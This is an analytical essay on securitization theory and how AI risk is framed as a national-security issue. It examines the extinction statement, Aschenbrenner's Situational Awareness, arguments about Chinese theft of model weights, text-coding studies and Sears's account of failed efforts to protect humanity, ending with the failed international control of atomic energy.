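# Securitization theory and AI safety advocacy: what happens when AI risk becomes a national-security matter

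## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory, a framework from international relations, describes how people come to accept a problem as a threat to survival, and how that acceptance frees a government to act outside the ordinary rules of debate, disclosure or law. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others at a peace research institute in Copenhagen developed it in the late 1980s and the 1990s, so their version is called the Copenhagen School. Scholars have since applied it mostly to migration, religion, climate change and epidemics. AI is a newer case. People who warn about advanced AI increasingly argue in the language of national security, and the theory helps explain what may change if a government comes to treat AI that way.

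AI safety advocates are researchers, nonprofits and commentators who press for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some mainly fear that developers will build systems more capable than people and fail to control them, with results that could include human extinction. Others worry more that people will use such systems to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Advocates disagree about how likely these outcomes are, and their proposals range from mandatory testing to an international halt. Most doubt that companies will deal with the danger unprompted, so they turn to governments.

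### Security as something a speaker does

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected to the assumptions, which he found in most writing on security, that security problems exist before anyone names them and that more security is always better. He challenged the first assumption with the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people perform some actions by speaking. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, names a ship or makes a bet performs a speech act, which changes the situation instead of describing it. Wæver thought that the word "security" works this way when a representative of the state says it. The speaker moves an issue into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means will block the danger.

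Security gets its special character as a category from war. Wæver saw a security problem as something that could destroy a state's political order or independence, and so "alter the premises for all other questions". A government that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide about schools and taxes, so the threat to sovereignty comes first and justifies maximum effort. He thought non-military problems could take on the same structure, with officials treating pollution or migration as they would an invading army.

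Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". Those in power can therefore use the label to take control of an issue, but they also take a risk. A leader who invokes national security stakes the state's authority on the outcome, and if the appeal fails, people start to doubt the regime itself. Small states often avoid calling a problem a security issue when they could do nothing about it anyway. Wæver's example is Finland in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

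Three years later, Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the fuller framework in *Security* (1998), which presents security as a type of politics that can arise in any field. The French response to Covid-19, which Baele and Thomson describe in *Securitization Theory*, illustrates the parts of the framework. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron declared that France was "at war". Macron was the securitizing actor, the one who declares that something valued faces destruction. The virus was the threat, and the nation and its citizens were the referent object, the thing in need of protection. Citizens were also the audience, whose acceptance the speaker has to win. The lockdown was the extraordinary measure, one that a government could hardly have imposed in normal times.

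Lobbyists and pressure groups can also be securitizing actors, which matters for studying AI safety advocates. The referent object can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species. In 1995 Wæver still insisted that the concept of security refers to the state, but later work on macrosecuritization extends the referent object to humanity as a whole.

The three authors also placed public issues on a scale. A non-politicized issue is one that the state does not deal with and the public does not debate. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so officials make decisions and spend money on it, and opponents can contest the decisions and the spending. A securitized issue is handled outside those procedures because the relevant people accept that it cannot wait for them. Issues can move in either direction along the scale, and the return from emergency treatment to ordinary debate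 is called desecuritization.

An issue's place on the scale depends on how people treat it, not necessarily on how much harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory article on the theory, compares road accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill many more people each year, yet since September 2001 governments have invoked terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

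A speech alone does not securitize an issue. The Copenhagen School calls the attempt a securitizing move, and the move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. Many speakers have made this move on climate change. Wæver noted an early example, in which James Baker, Secretary of State under the first President Bush, named environmental problems as "threats to the security of our citizens". But Oels (2012) applied the Copenhagen School's standard to climate change and found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures. By that standard, the attempts to securitize climate change had failed.

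Stritzel, in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), sets out the Copenhagen School's "facilitating conditions", which help a securitizing move succeed. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, which means talking about survival, urgency and action that takes priority over everything else. The speaker also needs authority in the eyes of the audience, and a defence minister starts with much more of it than a campaigner. Features of the alleged threat can also make the case easier or harder to believe, and an army at the border, for example, persuades people faster than a slow change in the atmosphere.

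### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver's objection to the second assumption, that more security is always better, came from Cold War Europe. Communist governments in the East tied public order to the regime's survival and saw almost any contact between their citizens and Western society as potentially dangerous. Reformers who pushed too hard gave them a pretext for a crackdown. The Western politicians behind détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, therefore tried to remove some of the threats the regimes could use as excuses. They accepted the status quo for the time being, hoping to make more room for ordinary political argument within it.

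Wæver reads the revolutions of 1989 as the failure of a speech act. He attributes this failure to the ruling groups' loss of confidence in their own account of the world. When the final crisis came, nobody wanted to take charge and call the country to order. He summed up the political lesson of the period as "less security, more politics!"

He then argued that environmentalists should not want the security label. Security thinking developed around deliberate conflicts between adversaries, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintended. The label also makes the problem the state's responsibility. Wæver cites Richard Moss, who warned that centralised responses suited to an armed attack are a poor fit for global environmental problems. Talk of security encourages people to look for the danger abroad and overlook their own country's contribution to it. It also favours the status quo, whether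 or not that deserves protection.

Buzan saw the attraction of the security label, which signals danger and mobilises people as few others can. Even so, he leaned towards treating the environment as part of the economic agenda, where producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count environmental costs, instead of "arming the state with emergency powers". Stefan Elbe later found the same trade-off with HIV/AIDS. In Baele and Thomson's summary of his work, securitizing the disease could raise awareness and unlock resources, but it also favoured national responses over international cooperation and moved the work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations, which had the power to override the civil liberties of people living with the virus.

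For the Copenhagen School, a successful securitization usually means that ordinary politics has failed to cope, and desecuritization is the "optimal long range option". But near the end of the 1995 essay, Wæver conceded that securitization may at times seem necessary. His example was that warnings about a fragmenting Europe might help to hold off a return to rivalry among its powers.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to democracies. Wæver developed it largely from one-party regimes, in which no court or opposition could refuse the government's claim. Baele and Thomson point out that the Copenhagen School assumed securitization necessarily narrows political debate. But in their account of the pandemic, critics demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and more proportionate measures during the emergency, and Sweden resisted the language of war altogether. Whether securitization shuts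 down public debate therefore has to be established in each case.

### What would count as evidence

Securitization theory depends heavily on the audience, but its original version gives little explanation of who the audience is or how to tell whether it has agreed. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) collects these criticisms. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that a threat claim resonate enough for someone to be able to justify emergency measures. This is a weaker requirement than the one Oels applied to climate change, since a government could meet it without taking any such measures. Another scholar proposed a change in policy as the indicator, which leaves open how large the change has to be.

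There may also be several audiences. Mark Salter distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which speakers face different expectations. Paul Roe separated moral support from a formal mandate. In his example, Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair won Parliament's agreement but not the public's moral support. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement actually empowers somebody to act. On this version of the theory, the best evidence of securitization is a vote, mandate or delegation of powers that followed from the threat claim, rather than opinion polls, which measure moral support.

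Stritzel thinks securitization theory is close to being two different theories. Wæver's early work treats the utterance as if it had a force of its own, while the 1998 book describes a negotiation between speaker and audience. Stritzel prefers the second version and argues that speakers and their words draw power from the setting, including the position the speaker already holds and the way people already talk about the subject. A researcher who follows him has to explain why a particular audience was receptive to a claim when it was made. Many studies offer little more than a collection of alarming quotations, which can't explain this. Baele and Thomson complain that authors in the field are almost never open about how they selected the speeches they analyse.

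Didier Bigo and the scholars around him, known as the Paris School, put less weight on speeches. Croft names Bigo and Jef Huysmans as the promoters of "insecuritization" theory, which he lists beside the Copenhagen School as a separate body of European work. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) treat making security and making insecurity as one process. They look for it in practices, which are everyday dealings that follow rules the participants may not consciously notice.

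The practices can be dull. For example, an agency links a police database to one that another office built for a different purpose, professionals from several ministries begin to meet regularly, or a government founds a specialist institution that then grows. Nobody has to announce an existential threat, and the public may come to see an issue as dangerous because security officials handle it. Bigo argued in the 1990s that European Union institutions had come to treat immigration this way.

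Evidence of this kind comes from budgets, staffing, data-sharing agreements and lists of who attends which meeting. Researchers can use it to find things they would miss by reading only speeches. But almost any administrative routine can start to look like securitization, and without a speech or a decision it is hard to say when the process began, or what would show that it had not happened. Some critics already complain that securitization has become a catch-all concept. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka place the Paris School outside securitization theory proper, but count it as part of the wider debate on what makes something a security problem.

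Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) responded to several writers who had suggested that risk was becoming the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at merely potential dangers. If they were right, the line between emergency and normality was dissolving, and the Copenhagen School's theory could explain little about the change. Corry therefore proposed a second kind of speech act, riskification, with its own logic. As Gaan states the underlying distinction, a threat directly causes harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible. For example, a hostile fleet is a threat, while building homes on a flood plain creates a risk.

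Corry distinguishes threats, which call for defence, from risks, which call for long-term precaution. Risk-based security policy works through regular institutions, with no enemy to defeat and no obvious end date. A researcher who accepts this distinction would not count a new inspection regime as securitization merely because officials justified it by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The evidence for securitization would still have to include an existential threat and a claim to step outside the rules. Corry's category also makes sense of cases like climate change, where Oels found no emergency measures even though governments had begun to act.

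The approaches can lead to different verdicts on the same event. Suppose a government sets up a permanent office to test powerful AI systems before release. If the office works under a published law that the legislature can amend, a strict follower of the Copenhagen School would see ordinary politics. A follower of Bigo would first ask whether the staff came from the intelligence services and who can read the results. In Corry's terms, the office looks like risk-based security policy, at least until someone uses it to justify powers the law does not provide.

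### Whether the threat is real

Securitization theory contains no test of whether a threat is real. Austin held that a performative sentence is neither true nor false and can only succeed or misfire, depending on the circumstances. Stritzel explains that when Wæver applied this idea to security, he shifted attention from whether a threat claim is true to what happens once somebody makes it. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, which did not exist. A securitization theorist could describe that episode in the same terms as an accurate warning of invasion. Likewise, finding that a government has securitized AI would not show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

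Critics see this as an evasion. People can be in danger without believing it, as most passengers on the Titanic were, and those passengers needed to know about the ship. Critical Legal Thinking reports complaints from two opposite directions. Mainstream security scholars say the Copenhagen School does not take threats to national security seriously enough, while others say the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve securitization because nothing less will mobilise the necessary resources. A theorist who recommends ordinary politics without first assessing the danger may be giving reckless advice.

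The usual reply is that the size of a danger and the best way to handle it are separate questions. Wæver granted that environmental threats are no less serious for being unintentional, but he doubted that thinking in terms of threat, defence and a central role for the state would help address them. Emergency powers can make a real problem worse, as Elbe feared in the case of AIDS, and a government can grant itself the same powers over a problem that turns out to be imaginary. Researchers can study what happens in either case without settling how serious the problem was.

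This defence of the theory's descriptive side seems right to many of its users and is hard to fault, but it gives less support to the preference for desecuritization. Anyone who recommends ordinary politics is weighing the harm from emergency powers against the harm from acting too slowly, and nobody can estimate the second without a view of how large and how near the danger is. The Copenhagen School's concepts do not supply that view. Rita Floyd proposed moral criteria for a justified securitization partly to fill this kind of gap.

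## How AI risk is presented as a security threat

A researcher can turn the Copenhagen School's concepts into five questions about any warning: who is speaking, what the speaker wants to protect, what threatens it, whose agreement the speaker needs and what the speaker wants done. Three examples from the debate about advanced AI show how much the answers vary. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence warning about human extinction. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a book-length essay about the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The third example is the common argument that China will steal American companies' model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

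| | Extinction statement | *Situational Awareness* | China-theft argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | AI researchers and company heads | A former OpenAI employee | Think-tank writers, AI companies, expert witnesses |
| Referent object | Humanity | The United States and the "free world" | The American lead in AI, and the security that depends on it |
| Threat | Advanced AI | A Chinese Communist Party that gets superintelligence first | Chinese spies and companies |
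| Audience | The public and governments | A few hundred insiders, and through them Washington | Congress, defence and intelligence officials |
| Measure demanded | A "global priority" | Military-grade secrecy and a race to stay ahead | Government help in guarding models |

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center devoted much of its press release to the signatories' credentials. This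 makes sense in Stritzel's terms, because a campaign group has little authority of its own. The company heads were odd speakers, though, since they were building the technology they warned about.

The referent object is humanity. The signatories named no enemy, and several were professors at Chinese universities, who would probably not have signed a warning about China.

The audience is harder to identify. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). In a preamble that appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center said it aimed to "open up discussion". This aim is unusual for a securitizing move, because people who make one usually want the audience to stop debating and let somebody act.

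The signatories also asked for very little. A "global priority" could mean anything from a research budget to an international ban. In the press release, Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and "global action", and cited past cooperation on nuclear risks, but he didn't propose suspending any normal procedures. The statement therefore presents an existential threat but doesn't demand extraordinary measures, and the Copenhagen School looks for both.

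### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner had inside knowledge from working on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He released his essay on 4 June 2024. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he had a financial interest in people believing it.

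He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most mental work at a human level, could arrive as soon as 2027. He expected copies of it to then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he compares the military effect to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of two or three decades destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leading side disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

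From this he concludes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". China is the main threat in the essay, but he also fears terrorists, rogue states and AI that its makers cannot control. He connects these dangers to the rivalry by arguing that a larger lead leaves more time for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but one only two months ahead would have no margin and would keep racing. He therefore values American victory both in itself and as a way of keeping humanity alive, which makes it hard to tell whether the referent object is the United States or humanity.

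The audience is unclear too. In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter, Aschenbrenner addresses readers as friends of the "few hundred people" who understand what is coming. Those people can't grant anybody emergency powers. The enabling audience, in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka's sense, would be officials in Washington. The essay is partly an attempt to bring about securitization and partly a forecast of it, since Aschenbrenner predicts that rapid progress will persuade those officials.

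In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman (posting as Deogin, 2024) counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and 6 of "humanity". He also found that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to a danger that AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. He classifies the essay as national securitization, in which the state is the referent object and a rival state is the threat, and argues that this framing makes the dangers worse.

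Counts like these are easy to repeat and give a fair idea of what a writer keeps coming back to, but they are poor evidence of what the writer wants to protect. A search for "humanity" misses "mankind", which Aschenbrenner uses three times in the closing chapter alone. Adding those uses would not help much, since one of them mentions mankind only as the builder of weapons. Aschenbrenner also says that an "existential race" is where "we face the greatest risks of self-destruction", so the phrase refers to a danger to everyone as well as to the rivalry. And 31 mentions in a text of well over a hundred pages mean little without a comparable text.

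The measures that Aschenbrenner accepts and rejects are better evidence for Futerman's classification. Aschenbrenner dismisses an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way" and calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side could gain so much by breaking it. He wants the United States to stay ahead, give up part of its lead for safety if necessary, and enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. Someone who put humanity first could support all of that, but only if they accepted his view that the rivalry leaves no other way.

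### The argument that China will steal the weights

Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for this in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*. A finished model is a large file of numbers, so a thief who copies it gets the result of enormous investment for almost nothing. He thinks the leading companies cannot stop a determined state. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4, on which only level 4 offers a chance against the most capable governments. By his account, the company placed itself at 0. He also cites the indictment of a Google employee who allegedly took AI code by pasting it into a notes application and exporting it as PDFs.

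Aschenbrenner argues that if China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and the United States would lose its lead and, with it, the time to make superintelligence safe. He says companies can't prevent this alone because only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and supply the expertise of its intelligence agencies. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave".

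Aschenbrenner supports the case for secrecy with a story from the Second World War. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, had no way to catch the mistake and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project.

In this argument, the theft of a company's file threatens a nation's survival because future superintelligent systems would decide wars. Without that claim, the theft is serious industrial espionage, which governments already handle with police and courts. Aschenbrenner accepts that stealing GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, would have done little for China.

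Other writers have adapted the argument for particular audiences. War on the Rocks (2025), a publication for defence readers, cited a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, written for the national-security outlet The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney focused on models that companies use internally before release, and warned that stolen copies could strengthen China's military and economy. Companies make a related case. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments like China's.

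A critic in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* objects that Anthropic merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. The objection applies to much of the theft argument, because someone could want model weights heavily guarded against terrorists, for example, without having an opinion on which country should lead.

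The premise about China's intentions is also open to question. Lohn (2026) told a commission that advises Congress on China that the country may want to steal weights, algorithms and chips, but appears to be in a different AI race from the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), saying that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Even Aschenbrenner thought that China's leaders probably did not yet take AGI seriously. A government can steal a useful technology without believing that it will decide the fate of the world, so these views don't make theft unlikely, but they do weaken the claim that theft would set off a race to the death.

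In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese firms of copying models by a different method, large-scale distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through millions of requests since late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

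A company that distils a model never touches its weights, so guards and sealed data centres would not stop it. The advisory is good evidence that Chinese companies want American capabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen one of the most capable general-purpose models. People in Washington describe both distillation and stealing a model's weights as theft. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood discussed distillation together with traditional espionage and possible future methods. He called the methods "inherently escalatory" and urged the government to act pre-emptively.

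### Coding a larger set of texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts, which they call speech acts. The texts came from government bodies, from technical and scientific organisations and experts, and from CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

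"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 tags, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The researchers identified two patterns in government texts by looking at which codes appeared together. In the threat-based pattern, officials name an opponent, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. In the risk-based pattern, they describe more diffuse dangers and propose regulation and monitoring. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once. But the patterns overlap, as "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and with "risk" 27 times. Two of the 25 texts fit neither pattern and treat AI as an ordinary political matter.

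The clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

| Share of all codes in the document | Commission report (2019) | Biden's order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the two institutions' mandates. They consider another explanation, that officials used more threat language under Trump and more risk language under Biden, but find too few texts to settle it.

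Technical organisations and experts mostly named humanity as the thing under threat, which makes their texts examples of macrosecuritization. Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, are among the exceptions that put the nation first. The researchers put the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, in the risk-based group. They classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because it mentions extinction and nuclear war. That classification is debatable, since "mitigating" and "risk" are risk-management terms and the signatories demanded no exceptional measures.

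Twenty-five hand-picked texts are enough to show that both patterns exist, but not how common either is. The researchers searched government websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their search favoured security language. They report no check by a second coder, and their press sample contains no conservative outlet. They also thank Futerman for his comments, so their reading of Aschenbrenner is not fully independent of Futerman's.

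The contrast between the commission and the order is also hard to interpret because the documents differ in author, year, administration and purpose. A commission on national security will write about the military, and an order that directs federal agencies will cover regulation, whether or not anyone is trying to securitize AI. The highest "militarization" figure in the study, 43.7%, comes from a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for legislators. The figure probably reflects the report's subject more than any call for emergency powers.

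Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk-based policy, but they do not think national securitization always harms everyone else. For example, if the US government made companies protect their model weights from China, terrorists would also find the weights harder to get.

### The United States, the European Union and China

An American sample can't show whether other governments talk about AI in the same way. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China for the years 2023 to 2025. Their corpus includes the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 words along the texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. The researchers scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

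NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang used these scores to build a network of terms for each government, and looked at which terms had the most connections and which were closest to "safety".

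In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517), and the steps for certifying a product, such as conformity assessment, were central to the network. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections, and the terms closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the term closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their account, European officials regulate AI as a product that needs a certificate, American officials regulate it as a system that should work reliably, and Chinese officials regulate it as a service that must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang expect these differences to obstruct international coordination even among governments that want it.

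The American result is much weaker than it looks. With a 15-word window, a word that occurs once in a text falls inside 15 windows. Guo and Zhang report exactly 15 windows for "robustness" and 15 for "reliability", so each word apparently occurs once in the whole American corpus. The European link is better supported, with "health" in 975 windows and "safety" in 715 of those. Guo and Zhang do not list their documents or say how many there are. The most frequent American term is "automated system", and "privacy" is also prominent, which suggests that the corpus covers consumer protection more than defence. That may be why their picture of the United States has so little in common with the one in the National Security Commission's report.

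Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI, and ask what happened afterwards. But certificates, industry-specific rules and registration requirements look like ordinary regulation, or like what Corry would call riskification. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng attributed this to China's historical anxieties about technology, the regime's concern for its own security and rivalry among the great powers. The paper also warned that securitization could turn the country's AI industry inward. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success had made Chinese officials worry about falling behind and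 about threats to the regime's ideology. They responded with rules for generative AI. Using a very different method, Guo and Zhang also found a concern with stability in Chinese policy. Chinese officials have a referent object of their own and see American AI as a danger to it, although the American theft argument presents China only as the threat.

### Whether any audience agreed

These studies examine what speakers said or what governments wrote, but none measures whether an audience accepted it. Zeng does identify the groups Beijing wanted to persuade. The American corpora also end before the US government's actions of 2026. A commentator in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes those actions as moving the question of who may use frontier models out of open politics.

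*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) infers acceptance from policy, treating visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a sign of successful securitization. But a government might adopt the same limits for ordinary trade or counter-espionage reasons.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the congressional "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds a strand of "AI nationalism", which ties AI to American business and democracy and leaves less room for criticism. But legislators who talk this way in a hearing have not yet authorised any action.

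Companies also use security language, sometimes for purposes that most AI safety advocates would oppose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that major AI companies adopted it in their submissions on the federal government's AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that national security is best served by policies that support "technological dynamism and open markets". An audience can accept that AI is a security matter and still draw the opposite conclusion from safety advocates about what to do.

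The best evidence of acceptance concerns Chinese copying of American AI models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. The bill describes the extraction of model capabilities by certain foreign entities as a threat to national security, and would direct the government to identify and punish it. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". Congress can grant powers, although a committee vote is not a law. The legislators endorsed a claim that a rival is taking American technology, which people can believe without thinking that AI might cause human extinction.

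## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

A government that treats AI as a security matter may want to protect its own country or to protect everyone, and these aims can lead to opposite policies. The United States should hurry if the main danger is that China builds superintelligence first, but both countries have a reason to slow down if the main danger is superintelligence itself. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, argued that the great powers have faced this kind of choice repeatedly since the 1940s, and that they neglect dangers to all of humanity when they think mainly about national survival. Futerman's criticism of Aschenbrenner relies heavily on Sears.

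### Security above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School at first concentrated on the middle level of world politics (Buzan and Wæver, 2009, *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*), where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. It expected most securitization to happen there because such groups easily come to see each other as threats, while speakers who want to protect individuals or the whole world have trouble finding an audience. A defence minister can ask a parliament for emergency powers, but someone who wants to protect humanity has no equivalent body to ask.

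Buzan and Wæver introduced macrosecuritization to describe securitization above the middle level. The referent object is larger than a state, and the threat is so broad that people come to see many smaller conflicts as part of it. During the Cold War, for example, governments presented local wars and strikes as episodes in the struggle between communism and the West. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about China's part in such debates, also applies the concept to the campaigns against nuclear weapons and climate change.

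The Cold War example suggests that a referent object can be larger than a state and still have a human enemy. Aschenbrenner's "free world" is one such object. Futerman allows that Aschenbrenner may sincerely want to protect everyone by spreading American values, but thinks that in practice this looks the same as protecting the United States. When the referent object is humanity, no group of people is left to be the enemy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, following Buzan and Wæver, suggest that this is a weakness, because a clear outsider strengthens a group's sense of identity. From here on, macrosecuritization means the attempt to protect humanity as a whole.

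### Sears's thesis

Sears completed his doctorate at the University of Toronto shortly before he died in March 2023. In his thesis, he asks why states so often fail to act on dangers to the entire species, a failure he calls macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and says that extraordinary action could avert it, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

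The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his summary of the argument. Because no world authority can act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the same problem, one about human survival and one about national survival. Agreement becomes possible if they accept the first, but if they accept the second, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat" and each government looks after its own power.

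Sears names three conditions that influence which account wins: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much influence the competing speakers have at home and what they stand to gain, and what political leaders believe about the threats.

Sears applied the theory to ten cases. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, reports how he sorted most of them. Futerman places the ozone hole among the successes, though he calls these only "(semi-)successful".

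| The great powers agreed to take extraordinary action | They did not |
|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight) | Global warming |
| Ozone hole | The climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

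Sears studied three of these in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

### How international control of the atom failed

Some physicists wanted international control of atomic weapons before anyone had used one. Niels Bohr proposed the idea to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, without success. In June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. After the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments took up the idea. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission in November 1945, the Soviet Union agreed in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution in January 1946.

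A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, worked out a technical plan for the State Department. In its report, published in March 1946, the panel doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a country diverting uranium from power stations to weapons. It therefore proposed that an international authority control the uranium supply and run the dangerous plants itself. Any government caught operating such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The panel also proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

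President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the controls were working. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses this line as an epigraph.

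Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with governments banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before they worked out the controls. His proposal also kept the veto. Each side was asking the other to take the risk. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the Americans still had weapons, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy those weapons without knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

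In July the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's proposal contains both of Sears's accounts. Baruch spoke about the survival of the world, but his terms protected the American monopoly until the end. It is less certain that this framing caused the failure. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work. Its online summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that the case for international control only half persuaded Truman and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might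 have rejected a more generous offer too.

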